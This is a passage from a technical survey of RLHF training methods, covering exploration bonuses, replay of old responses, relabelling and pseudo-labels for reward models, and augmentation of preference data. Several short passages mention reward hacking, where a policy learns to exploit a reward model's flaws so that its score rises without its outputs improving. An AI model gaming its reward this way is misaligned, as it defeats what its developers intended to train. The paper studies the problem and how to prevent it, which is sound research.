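That guarantee depends heavily on β. The bound on the loss includes the factor exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 but about 485 million when β is 0.05, a value language-model developers use. The same exponential appears in the limit on passive exploration that Foster and colleagues cite, so the two results are compatible. Ordinary sampling is enough when the KL penalty is strong or the starting model covers good responses well, but it can need an enormous number of labels when neither holds. How often real tasks meet neither condition is still an open question.

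Experiments with bonuses have so far shown modest gains. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduce DEPO, whose bonus is larger for pairs unlike those the judge has already compared. They represent each pair by the difference ψ between the model's internal representations of the two responses, and measure its unfamiliarity as

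b = γ √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ),

where V summarises the pairs compared so far and γ sets the scale. The table shows win rates in per cent after three rounds of training an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A reward model supplied the labels and also scored the first two columns, while AlpacaEval 2 uses a different judge.

| Method | Prompts like the training ones | General prompts | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
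| Online DPO, no bonus | 72.5 | 91.2 | 36.1 |
| XPO | 72.9 | 91.6 | 38.2 |
| POPO | 73.2 | 92.4 | 40.1 |
| DEPO | 74.1 | 92.8 | 41.6 |

All three bonus methods did better than plain online DPO, but by less than two points in the first two columns. The larger gains on AlpacaEval 2 are more encouraging because the policies were not trained to score well with its judge. DEPO also helped on programming problems, where test results determined which program was better. It raised the success rate on medium-difficulty problems from 14.5% to 18.8%.

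The bonus's weight needs careful tuning. When Zhang and colleagues doubled it or cut it to a tenth, DEPO's win rate on general prompts fell to about 90%, lower than online DPO with no bonus. To find the right weight, a developer would need a reliable automatic judge or extra comparisons, which would reduce any label savings from the bonus.

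## Reuse of old samples in language-model training

PEBBLE relabels its replay buffer because SAC keeps learning from transitions that earlier versions of the reward model scored. Standard RLHF for language models mostly avoids such outdated rewards because the reward model stays the same while the policy trains, and the policy learns from new responses instead of a large store of old ones. Since 2024, researchers have begun to reuse old responses, mainly to save computing time, but their methods rarely need to recompute rewards.

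### Why there are few old rewards to correct

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an on-policy loop as the default, with each batch of responses scored before the policy trains on it. GRPO normally works the same way, using each response for one update and then discarding it, according to *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026).

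Even this loop is slightly off-policy. The PPO runs for *Llama 2* generated 512 responses at a time and took one training step on each group of 64. By the eighth step, the policy differed slightly from the one that had generated the responses, though the reward model was unchanged.

Old rewards also do less damage when no value function is trained on them. In SAC, one wrong reward distorts the estimated values of earlier states too, whereas the score for a text response already covers the whole response. PPO trains a value function, but only on fresh responses, and GRPO has none. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, suggests that language-model training has stayed mostly on-policy because values are hard to learn from old text, given the huge number of possible actions, sparse rewards and long horizons.

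A frozen reward model can still go out of date in another sense. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) points out that it typically learns from the initial policy's responses and becomes "stale" as the policy moves away from them. Relabelling cannot fix this, because the fault is in the reward model, not the stored scores. The paper's alternative is to have a general language model rate each new response directly on a scale from 1 to 10.

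### Importance ratios over long responses

A policy that learns from old responses has to allow for the fact that it would no longer write them with the same probability. The standard correction is the importance ratio,

ρ = π(y|x) / μ(y|x),

where μ is the policy that wrote response y and π is the current one. Multiplying each response's contribution by ρ makes the old sample behave, on average, like a fresh one. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the ratio is a product too. If the current policy is 1% likelier to choose each of 500 tokens, the ratio is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. If it is 1% less likely each time, the ratio is 0.0066.

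These figures apply when every token's probability shifts in the same direction. Independent random shifts of about 1% would largely cancel out, and the ratio would usually stay between 0.8 and 1.25. But RLHF gives one score to a whole response, which tends to raise or lower the probabilities of its tokens together.

A few large ratios can dominate a batch. The effective sample size measures this:

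ESS = (sum of the ratios)² / (sum of the squared ratios).

If 63 responses in a batch of 64 have a ratio of 1 and the other has a ratio of 145, the effective sample size is about two, meaning the batch carries about as much information as two equally weighted responses. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a falling effective sample size reliably predicts noisier training on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size drops, and training stayed stable with responses up to 128 steps old.

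Other methods limit the ratio directly. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) applies a separate ratio to each token and caps it at 2. In the example above, every token would have a weight of 1.01, and the factor of 145 would not arise. This introduces some bias, because a token's ratio does not reflect how much the probability of the preceding text has changed. *ExGRPO* (2025) replaces a ratio w with w/(w + β), which never exceeds 1.

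SAC doesn't need these ratios because its value targets don't depend on which policy chose the action. This makes reusing old experience much easier in PEBBLE than in methods that train a language model directly on its scored responses.

### The cost of rescoring

PEBBLE's three small reward models perform about 4 × 10¹¹ multiplications to relabel a million transitions. A reward model with seven billion weights performs roughly seven billion multiplications per token, so rescoring a million 500-token responses would take 3.5 × 10¹⁸, almost nine million times as many. One pass would take nearly five hours on a graphics card that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ multiplications per second, while PEBBLE's relabeling takes seconds.

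A large developer could spare the five hours that rescoring takes. Rescoring is also faster than generating new responses with a policy of the same size, because a reward model processes all the tokens in parallel while a policy generates them one after another. Computing time is therefore a reason to rescore less often than PEBBLE does, but it doesn't explain why language-model developers hardly rescore at all. With a frozen reward model, rescoring would only reproduce the scores they already had.

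### Asynchronous RLHF

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses old responses to keep hardware busy. Normally, the policy generates responses and trains on them in turn, which leaves some hardware idle. In this system, one graphics card generates the next batch while the others train on the last one, so the policy always learns from responses that are one step old. The reward model is fixed, so the rewards don't go out of date and the system scores each response only once.

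One study tested how much delay RLHF tolerates by having a summarisation policy write N batches of 512 summaries before training on any of them, with N ranging from 1 to 64. At N = 64, a full run of 256 updates contains only four rounds of writing. PPO did about as well with N at 2 as at 1, but its win rate fell steadily at higher values. Online DPO held up best and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at 64. Larger policies were also more robust to old responses, while larger reward models made no difference. Every stored reward matched the reward model in use, so the drops in performance came from the age of the responses, and relabelling would not have reduced them.

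With a delay of one step, asynchronous training performed as well as synchronous training. An eight-billion-parameter chatbot won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers under either method, and asynchronous training took 38% less time. On school mathematics problems, a one-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% after 129 minutes of asynchronous training and 52.2% after 218 minutes of synchronous training. Noukhovitch and colleagues call the second result "68% faster" and suggest that the approach may suit reasoning even better than chat. However, the 68% is an increase in speed, while the 38% is a reduction in time. The mathematics model's training time fell by 41%, so the two tasks benefited about equally.

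In the same paper, training up to three times on each batch raised the win rate of the two smaller policies for a given number of responses, but also moved them further from the SFT model. The Allen Institute used the paper's one-step method for Tülu 3.

### New reward models and old responses

Iterated RLHF, which repeats the labelling and training steps in rounds, does change the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) estimates the benefit under simplifying assumptions. If d is the square root of the final KL divergence from the starting policy, splitting the training into k rounds raises the true score by

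c · d · log k,

where c is a constant fitted to experiments. Going from one round to four adds 1.39cd, but going from four to eight adds only 0.69cd.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a small policy, with a larger reward model as the judge. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far gave the best results, and the gains levelled off after three rounds. The old labels remained valid because the judge did not change. In each round, the policy trained on new responses scored by the new reward model, so there were no old rewards to recompute.

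The best version also restarted the policy from the SFT model in every round. When training continued from the previous policy instead, the policy could not recover from having learned to exploit an earlier reward model's mistakes. Its average true score was zero or below in the last two rounds.

Meta's method for *Llama 2* comes closer to a replay buffer. The developers sampled several answers to each prompt from the latest model, scored them with their best reward model, and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answers. At first they used only answers from the preceding version, but the third version became worse at some things, such as rhyming lines in poems. They then added the best answers from all earlier versions to prevent this forgetting, rather than to save samples or labels. They report that the change fixed the problem but give no figures.

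*Llama 2* does not specify whether the newest reward model rescored the older answers. If old and new answers to a prompt competed for selection, the same model would have to score both for a fair comparison, because the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the absolute level of the scores. An answer that one reward model scores 3.1 may be worse than an answer that the next scores 2.8. If Meta instead kept each round's winners, it avoided this problem, but answers that an early reward model had overrated could have stayed in the data.

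### Experience replay for reasoning models

Reasoning models have revived interest in replay because their responses are long. *ReFlow* (2026) reports that generating these responses is often the slowest part of training, and it fills a batch with old responses when too few new ones are ready. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes new responses as relatively easy to generate, because this requires only running the model, not a resource-intensive environment. These views are compatible because a single response is easy to obtain compared with a human label or time on a physical robot, but training needs so many responses that generating them can still take most of the hours.

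These models train mostly on problems with checkable answers. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, so relabelling an old sample would give it the same reward.

An old response's value to the policy can change, making its stored advantage out of date even when its stored reward is still correct. GRPO trains on the advantage, which is a response's reward minus the average for its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65. If the policy improves and the same answer is placed in a group in which seven of eight are correct, its advantage is 0.38.

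*RLEP* (2025) deals with this by recalculating the advantages. It keeps a pool of correct answers from earlier training and adds some to each group of new answers. This helps most on hard problems. If all eight new answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. Adding two correct answers from the pool gives them an advantage of 2 and the wrong ones −0.5. *ExGRPO* similarly mixes one old response into a group of new ones. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) stores and reuses whole groups, which preserves the original comparisons. It selects groups by how much the policy can still learn from them and how well they fit its current behaviour.

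Yoo and colleagues store individual responses, delete them when they are too old, and favour those with large advantages. Their method outperformed GRPO and simple replay on five mathematics benchmarks, with three sizes of Qwen3. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports results equal to or better than GRPO's on mathematics and programming, with fewer samples. It leaves off-policy value functions, the part of SAC that makes outdated rewards so harmful, to future work.

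*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a replay system for agents that stores complete episodes with their rewards. It resembles PEBBLE in going through the entire buffer, which it does once per iteration, but it recomputes only each episode's priority and leaves the rewards unchanged. The priority falls with age and affects how likely the episode is to be used in training. A pass over 100,000 episodes takes 50 to 100 milliseconds because it doesn't require running a neural network on them.

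### Rewriting the instruction to fit the response

Language-model researchers also use "relabelling" for a different operation. PEBBLE keeps the task and corrects the reward, whereas hindsight relabelling pairs a failed attempt with a different task that the attempt did accomplish. The idea comes from robotics, where an agent that misses its target can still learn how to reach the place it ended up.

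Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied hindsight relabeling to text in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*. One of them, Pieter Abbeel, also co-wrote *PEBBLE*. The model answers each question under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". A program checks the answer against the training data and, if it is wrong, changes "correct" to "wrong" in the instruction. The model then learns by ordinary supervised training to produce each answer under the instruction that matches it. This lets it learn from wrong answers as well as correct ones, without a reward model.

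The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a FLAN-T5-large model on five of the 12 reasoning tasks, but the averages cover all 12. The fourth column gives results for a method that imitates correct answers and discards the rest.

| Task | Before training | PPO | Correct answers only | Hindsight relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking five shuffled objects | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 61.2 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 6.6 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 42.6 |
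| Geometric shapes | 9.7 | 11.0 | 66.7 | 90.3 |
| Object counting | 31.0 | 33.0 | 56.7 | 65.0 |
| Penguins in a table | 46.7 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| Average of 12 tasks | 26.8 | 34.7 | 56.2 | 67.7 |

More than half of the method's average advantage over imitating correct answers comes from the first two tasks, where the other methods did no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues concede that PPO performed poorly despite extensive tuning, so the comparison is weak evidence about how the method would compare with a PPO run that works well. Besides rewritten instructions, their method relied on label smoothing and a term that keeps the answers varied. Accuracy on a three-object logic task fell from 91.7% to 23.3% without label smoothing, and to 48.3% without the other term.

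Two recent methods extend the idea to agents. In *AgentHER* (2026), one language model writes a new user request that a failed attempt would have satisfied, and a second model checks whether the attempt satisfies it. For example, if an agent was asked to book the cheapest flight but booked a direct one, its attempt could become an example of booking a direct flight. *RELACE* (2026) adds the final outcome to the agent's prompt and measures how much this changes the probability of each action the agent took. The change indicates how far the action contributed to the outcome.

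None of these methods corrects rewards from an outdated reward model, and they could also need PEBBLE's kind of relabelling. For example, Zhang and colleagues suggest using a reward model to write instructions such as "give me an answer that ranks about 75% in training data". If that reward model changed, the rankings in the stored instructions would be out of date.

### When relabelling would become useful

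Relabelling is useful when the reward model changes during training and the policy also learns from old responses. Most current methods have only one of these features. The replay systems for reasoning reuse old responses but have a fixed checker. Several other systems, including Asghari and colleagues' online algorithm, update the reward model but score only new responses.

*Cooper* (2025) updates its reward model after every policy update, which gives the policy less chance to exploit a fixed weakness in the reward model. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model, using comparisons of the policy's own outputs and no new human labels. If either system kept a replay buffer, the stored rewards would go out of date whenever the reward model changed, as they would in PEBBLE without relabeling.

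Rescoring old answers would take more computation in *EvoRubrics* (2026), which trains a second model to write scoring criteria while the policy learns. A judge model scores every new answer under every new set of criteria. With four sets per step, rescoring 10,000 old answers would take 40,000 extra judgements each time the criteria changed.

The case for relabelling is stronger in long agent tasks, because new samples can be slow to collect. An episode of browsing and running programs might take half an hour and produce a 50,000-token record, which the seven-billion-weight reward model from the earlier example could reprocess in about two seconds. *ARCO* (2026) already trains a suitable reward model alongside the policy. The model scores each step of an episode, and the scores add up to the reward for the final outcome. If the system reused old episodes, their outcome rewards would remain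 valid, but their step scores would need relabelling.

However, an old episode would still be unsafe to reuse even if its rewards were correct. If the agent itself wrote 5,000 of the 50,000 tokens and each became 1% more likely, the importance ratio would be about 4 × 10²¹. Relabelling could not help language-model agents much without a value function like SAC's or a strict limit on the age of stored episodes.

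## Pseudo-labels for unlabelled text comparisons

Pseudo-labelling should transfer to text more easily than relabelling, because it doesn't require the policy to learn from old samples. It needs only a reward model and unlabelled pairs, which a language model can produce by writing two responses to any prompt. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SSRM, the closest text counterpart of SURF's method. In the paper's experiments, SSRM came close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on all the labels. Later experiments with far fewer labels gave mixed results.

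### How SSRM works

SSRM trains a preference model that takes a prompt and both responses together as input and outputs A or B. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to that output. Training has four steps.

1. Fine-tune an instruction-tuned language model on the labelled pairs.
2. Use the resulting model to predict the winner of every unlabelled pair.
3. Keep the predictions with a probability of at least 0.8 as pseudo-labels, and add the labelled pairs.
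4. Fine-tune the original language model again on the combined set.

Steps 2 to 4 run three times. The probability threshold of 0.8 is much looser than SURF's 0.99. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these correspond to score differences of 1.4 and 4.6.

Restarting from the original model in step 4 probably matters more than it seems. Confident pseudo-labels provide a weak gradient, which SURF strengthens by cropping the clips. SSRM instead gives the labels to a model that has not learned them yet, though He et al. restarted for a different reason, to avoid overfitting from repeated passes over the same data.

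They mixed eight public preference datasets into a set of 700,000 pairs and hid most of the labels. Llama3-8B had labels for one-sixteenth of the pairs (43,750) and Gemma-2B for one-quarter (175,000). A third model, PairRM, was already a trained reward model and received only unlabelled pairs from another dataset.

The main test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it picks the preferred response, averaged over four categories, so random guessing scores about 50.

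| Stage | Llama3-8B | Gemma-2B | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 51.99 | 48.34 | 58.03 |
| Labelled fraction only | 68.83 | 52.44 | – |
| First round of pseudo-labels | 78.98 | 55.34 | 68.69 |
| Second round | 82.78 | 62.24 | 68.98 |
| Third round | 84.19 | 62.54 | 70.12 |
| All labels | 86.21 | 65.76 | – |

SSRM closed 88% of the gap between partial and full labelling for Llama and 76% for Gemma. In Llama's last round, 308,000 of the 351,750 training pairs had pseudo-labels. The gains levelled off by the third round, which added 1.4 points for Llama and 0.3 for Gemma.

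The category scores vary more than the averages. Gemma's accuracy on Reasoning fell from 51.6% to 41.4% in the first round and rose to 68.1% in the second, which accounts for nearly all of that round's gain. Swings this large suggest that another run could produce noticeably different averages.

Results were weakest on Chat Hard, a category of difficult conversational pairs. Gemma ended at 35.7%, worse than guessing, and PairRM fell from 53.3% to 43.0%. Llama rose from 40.8% to 64.0% in two rounds but fell to 59.2% in the third. He and colleagues explain that the Chat category tends to favour longer responses and Chat Hard simpler ones, so a small model that improves on one can get worse on the other. Gemma reached only 37.5% with all the real labels, so pseudo-labels were not the main cause of its low score.

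### How much labelling SSRM saves

Llama3-8B scored 83.72 when trained on a quarter of the labels without pseudo-labels. SSRM scored 84.19 with one-sixteenth of the labels, so three rounds of pseudo-labelling replaced about 131,000 labels. Training on all 700,000 labels scores only 2.5 points higher than training on a quarter of them. He and colleagues therefore expected pseudo-labels to add little when starting from a quarter, and chose to start from one-sixteenth because it left more room to improve. The large gain in the table depends partly on that choice.

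At two minutes each, 131,000 human labels would take about 4,400 hours. SSRM's extra computation is small by comparison. Its four training runs process about 781,000 pairs in total, slightly more than one run on the full dataset, which took 128 GPU-hours. Predicting 656,000 winners three times adds roughly the same amount of computation, if each prediction takes a third as much as a training step.

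However, labelling would be harder in a new project than in this experiment. The unlabelled pairs came from datasets whose creators had already chosen the prompts, collected contrasting responses and recorded a winner. A developer who samples two responses from one good model will get more pairs that are close in quality, like those that made Llama 2's later labels less useful.

Some of the hidden labels originally came from models. One of the eight datasets is UltraFeedback, which *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example of labels distilled from a stronger judge model. PairRM's label count of zero is also misleading, since *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that its original training used about 500,000 comparisons. Even Llama's 43,750 labels are two-thirds of the number Stiennon and colleagues collected for their whole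 summarisation project.

RewardBench measures the accuracy of the reward model, but a more accurate reward model does not guarantee a better policy. He et al. ran one small test of whether SSRM also improves the policy. They labelled the same pairs with two Gemma reward models, one partly supervised and one trained with SSRM, then trained a pretrained Gemma-2B on each set of labels with DPO. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers out of ten, Gemma-2B scored 1.41 before DPO, 1.76 after training on the partly supervised model's labels, and 2.29 after training on the SSRM model's labels. The higher score with SSRM is encouraging, but all three policies were very poor, and the test did not include a policy trained on the real labels.

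### When self-training adds information

Pseudo-labels contain no new human judgement, so all the information in the retrained model comes from the original labels, the language model's earlier training and the unlabelled text. Self-training helps when the unlabelled text shows which features of good answers occur together.

Suppose the labels teach a model to prefer mathematics answers that show their working, and it confidently labels thousands of new pairs on that basis. In those pairs, the answers that show their working also tend to give the right units, so the retrained model learns to prefer correct units too. It can then judge pairs in which neither answer shows working, which the first model could not do. But if the first model had learned to prefer longer answers, the second would learn to prefer whatever features usually accompany length.

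The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Suppose 90% of 1,000 pseudo-labels are correct. If the 100 wrong ones are scattered evenly over all kinds of pairs, correct labels outnumber them nine to one in each kind, and the retrained model can become more accurate than the labels it was trained on. If the wrong labels fall on exactly the 100 pairs in which the shorter answer was better, every pair of that kind trains the model to prefer the longer answer. A confidence threshold won't remove these labels, because the model assigns a high probability to the longer answer being better.

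He et al. checked whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. After the initial supervised training, Gemma was right more often than its probabilities implied. After three rounds of SSRM, its confidence closely matched its accuracy, especially when confidence was high, which supports using a confidence threshold. But this match is averaged over all pairs, so it can look good even when errors cluster in one kind of pair. Llama's final accuracy, for example, was 98% on Chat and 59% on Chat Hard.

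Self-training can improve accuracy even in a category where the model starts out poor. Gemma's accuracy on the benchmark's Safety pairs rose from 31% to 54% with self-training. The training pairs it labelled with high confidence were probably different from those Safety pairs, and easier.

### Where other methods get their pseudo-labels

Four other methods also train on labels that the system produces for itself, but differ in which model assigns them and what it labels.

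| Method | Source of the pseudo-label | What it labels | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRM | Preference model from the previous round | Pairs from existing datasets | Probability of at least 0.8 |
| SER | Reward model from the previous round | Pairs from existing datasets | Easy pairs first, then harder ones |
| SPA | The policy's own DPO reward | Two new responses from the policy | Keeps all pairs, softens the least certain labels |
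| SSPO | The policy's reward, compared with a single threshold | Single responses from a fine-tuning dataset | None |
| SAVE | Reward model's score, compared with an average for the prompt | New responses from the policy | A margin that shrinks during training |

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes the method closest to SSRM, called SER. SER starts from 15% of a dataset's labels and gives each response a probability of being good. It first uses pairs with one response above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. Later it uses pairs whose probabilities differ by at least 0.3, even if both responses look good or both look bad. The table shows reward-model accuracy, in per cent, for Llama 3 8B.

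| Dataset | 15% of labels | SER | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 56.9 | 68.6 | 70.5 |
| Reddit summaries | 58.0 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| StackOverflow | 69.0 | 70.8 | 69.0 |

Huang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO. On HH-RLHF, all the policies trained with SER beat the SFT models in GPT-4's evaluations, and policies trained with more accurate reward models generally performed better.

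The paper gives a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next, assuming that the first model and its confident predictions are each right more than half the time. Those assumptions are too weak, because a model that is 70% accurate could get worse by training on labels that are 60% correct. The experiments also contradict the conclusion, since a second round of easy pairs lowered the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on UltraFeedback. That round helped least overall, and harder pairs then brought further gains.

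### Labels from the policy's own reward

In Spread Preference Annotation (SPA), the policy labels its own responses, without a separate reward model. Kim and colleagues first train a Mistral model with DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, 3.3% of the dataset. The trained model then writes two responses to each new prompt and labels as better the one whose probability has risen more relative to the SFT model. If one response has become 20 times as likely and the other five times as likely, the DPO formula with β at 0.1 gives a probability of 0.53 that the first is preferred. SURF and SSRM would discard such an uncertain label, but SPA keeps it.

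AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare a policy's answers with GPT-4's on 805 instructions. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Training of the Mistral model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| DPO on 3.3% of the labels | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO on all the labels | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| New responses labelled by PairRM | 9.5% | 11.9% |
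| SPA | 21.1% | 15.4% |

SPA did better than labelling with PairRM, although PairRM had trained on about 250 times as many comparisons. Kim and colleagues suggest that a fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses change, whereas the policy's own reward changes with them. The two methods were about equal after the first round and diverged in the second. On MT-Bench, labelling with PairRM scored slightly higher, at 6.98 against 6.94.

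He et al. argue that training on every pseudo-label would leave a model no better than it started, yet SPA keeps them all and still improves the model. One likely reason is that each round of DPO pushes the policy further in the direction it has already moved from the SFT model. If a small dataset taught the policy the right direction but moved it only a short way, extra rounds can help without adding any information about preferences. Extra rounds also exaggerate side effects. SPA's responses grew longer, which Kim et al. list as a limitation, and correcting for length cuts SPA's gain over DPO trained on the same labels from 13.5 points to 6.4.

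Even without preference labels, the method raised the win rate of an instruction-tuned Mistral from 6.3% to 9.8%, using the pretrained base model as the reference. The information behind this gain must have come from the instruction tuning, since the reward in this version measures how that tuning had changed the model's behaviour.

### Labels for single responses

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, label unpaired responses from ordinary question-and-answer data collected for supervised fine-tuning. Their method, SSPO, treats a response as a winner if its reward is above a threshold δ and as a loser if it is below. The reward is the policy's average log-probability per token, times a constant. To set δ, SSPO estimates the reward distributions of winners and losers in the labelled pairs, then picks the value that would misclassify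 the fewest responses.

A theorem supports the threshold. It treats the rewards as independent samples and assumes that their distributions have thin tails, with a higher mean μ_w for winners than μ_l for losers. If there are n labelled pairs and

n · [exp(−t₁²/2σ_l²) + exp(−t₂²/2σ_w²)] ≤ α,

then, with probability at least 1 − α, the threshold δ = μ_l + t₁ = μ_w − t₂ lies above every losing reward and below every winning one. Here σ_l and σ_w measure the spread of the two sets.

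This condition is very demanding. With 611 pairs, a 5% chance of failure and a spread of 1 for both sets, t₁ and t₂ must each be about 4.5, so the two means must be nine standard deviations apart. If a reward model picks the right response in 70% of pairs and its scores for good and bad responses follow bell curves of equal width, the means are only 0.74 standard deviations apart, and even the best threshold mislabels 36% of single responses. The theorem therefore guarantees reliable pseudo-labels only when the model already separates good and bad responses almost perfectly, and such a model would have little need for them.

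Using one threshold for all prompts can also mislabel answers because a reward model may score every answer to one prompt higher than every answer to another, regardless of quality. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores the two answers to one prompt 101 and 100, and those to another prompt 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 50 would label both answers to the first prompt good and both answers to the second bad. Pairwise training doesn't correct this, because adding a constant to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. SSPO's reward is less arbitrary because it comes from probabilities, but answers to predictable questions still get higher scores whatever their quality. *PerSPL*, which trains reward models for individual users, reduces the problem by penalising any pair whose average score is far from zero.

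Despite these weaknesses, SSPO performed well in Lee and colleagues' tests. With Mistral, 611 UltraFeedback labels and 20,786 unlabelled responses, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7%, compared with 17.0% for DPO and 18.2% for SPA. With Llama 3 and the same labels, SSPO scored 14.8%, almost the same as SSRM's 14.9%. Training relies on the labelled pairs at first and gradually shifts to the pseudo-labels, and the weight of the labelled pairs can fall as low as 3%.

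A toy experiment shows why good results alone do not prove that SSPO has learned people's preferences. The task was to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest. In one version, half of the labels were swapped, so they gave no overall indication of which word was better. SSPO still scored 76% with ten labelled pairs, but only 56% with 100. The high score must have come from chance or from the language model's existing tendencies, which self-training then strengthened. A tendency to favour long words could instead have produced a score well below 50%.

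### A separate reference point for each prompt

SAVE, the method in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, uses a separate threshold for each prompt. During training, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a second output of the reward model estimates their average score. SAVE labels responses above this estimated average as good and those below it as bad, then trains the reward model to move the two groups' scores further apart.

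Suppose four responses score 2.0, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.1, with an average of 1.1. Early in training, the margin might exclude the middle two, leaving the first as good and the last as bad. The margin later shrinks until all four are included.

Wang and colleagues argue that a policy trained to maximise reward will come to produce responses that the reward model scores wrongly, so it keeps supplying useful training examples. But the reward model still supplies the labels, so if the response that scored 2.0 exploits a flaw in that model, SAVE labels the response good and raises its score further. A person or an independent judge could catch the mistake.

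The measured gains are modest. Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Training a policy with the improved reward model raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.7% to 54.2%. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues had also used the policy's responses to improve a reward model. They turned the responses into synthetic preference pairs and added these to the reward model's training data.

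### Too few labels or too many

Weak supervision replaces the model's own predictions with simple hand-written rules, based on features that tend to go with preferred responses. Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, found that labels from such rules helped when the original labelled set was small, but less as it grew. Similarly, SER's average gain was 2.4 points on StackOverflow, where the seed models were already almost as accurate as fully supervised ones, compared with 7.9 points across all four datasets.

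Very small labelled sets can also limit the benefit. With 0.8% of UltraFeedback's labels, or about 500 pairs, two rounds of SPA improved on DPO's length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points. The gain was 7.2 points with 3.3% of the labels and stayed at that level with 10%. Self-training seems to work best when the first model is accurate enough to label new pairs but still has much room to improve. SURF's largest gains came with 50 to 100 labels, but its labels contained no errors and each reward model had only one simple task to learn.

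### Use outside the original papers

None of these five methods appears in the published recipes from Stiennon and colleagues to Rufus-Air. The code for SSRM is public in an open collection of reward-modelling tools, but the clearest examples of outside use are comparisons in later research. Xu and colleagues discuss SSRM, SPA and SSPO but don't include them in their experiments because these methods do not learn separate preferences for each user. Lee and colleagues reran SSRM and SPA alongside SSPO. The next table compares the length-controlled win rates of SSRM and plain DPO in their tests on general and medical questions.

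| Data and model family | Labels | DPO | SSRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, Mistral | 611 | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| General, Mistral | 6,113 | 18.0% | 16.2% |
| General, Llama 3 | 611 | 12.1% | 14.9% |
| General, Llama 3 | 6,113 | 13.0% | 15.1% |
| Medical, Mistral | 1,093 | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Medical, Mistral | 10,935 | 11.2% | 13.1% |
| Medical, Llama 3 | 1,093 | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| Medical, Llama 3 | 10,935 | 7.8% | 12.9% |

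SSRM helped in all four Llama comparisons but only one of the four with Mistral. The label budgets in these comparisons were much smaller than the 43,750 labels in the original Llama experiment. He et al. had warned that a model trained on very few labels might not have learned enough to label the rest, which may explain some of the losses. But it doesn't explain why SSRM helped Llama and hurt Mistral with the same number of labels. A developer would have to test the method on each new model, which takes extra labels or a judge model that could have labelled the pairs directly.

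## Augmented preference data for text

SURF's temporal cropping saves labels by cutting shorter clips out of each labelled pair, which is risky when a single moment decides the comparison. In text, one line can be decisive, so language-model researchers have tried other ways of altering preference data. Most of these methods aim to prevent reward hacking, where a policy's score rises without its outputs improving, rather than to save labels.

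### Changes that leave a preference intact

Suppose a problem asks for the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2.5 hours. Two four-line solutions share their first three lines, which state the distance and time, give the formula, and calculate 180 / 2.5 = 72. The last line is "The speed is 72 km/h" in solution A and "The speed is 75 km/h" in solution B, and a judge prefers A.

If both solutions lose their last line, the remaining texts are the same. The reward model gives them equal scores whatever its weights, so it learns nothing from the label. Random crops like SURF's can even reverse the preference. If the crop keeps lines 1 and 2 of A but lines 2 and 3 of B, only B's excerpt contains the correct calculation, yet the label still favours A. Of the nine ways to keep two consecutive lines from each solution, only three include the mistake that decided the label.

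Other changes are safer. A model that reads both responses together can learn to favour whichever comes first, so *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) randomly swaps the two responses along with their label. Another option is to make the same change to both responses, which *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) points out only has to preserve their ranking. Adding ten quotation marks to each side of a response may make its style worse, but it affects both responses equally, so the better one should stay better. The same applies to shortening the variable names in two programs.

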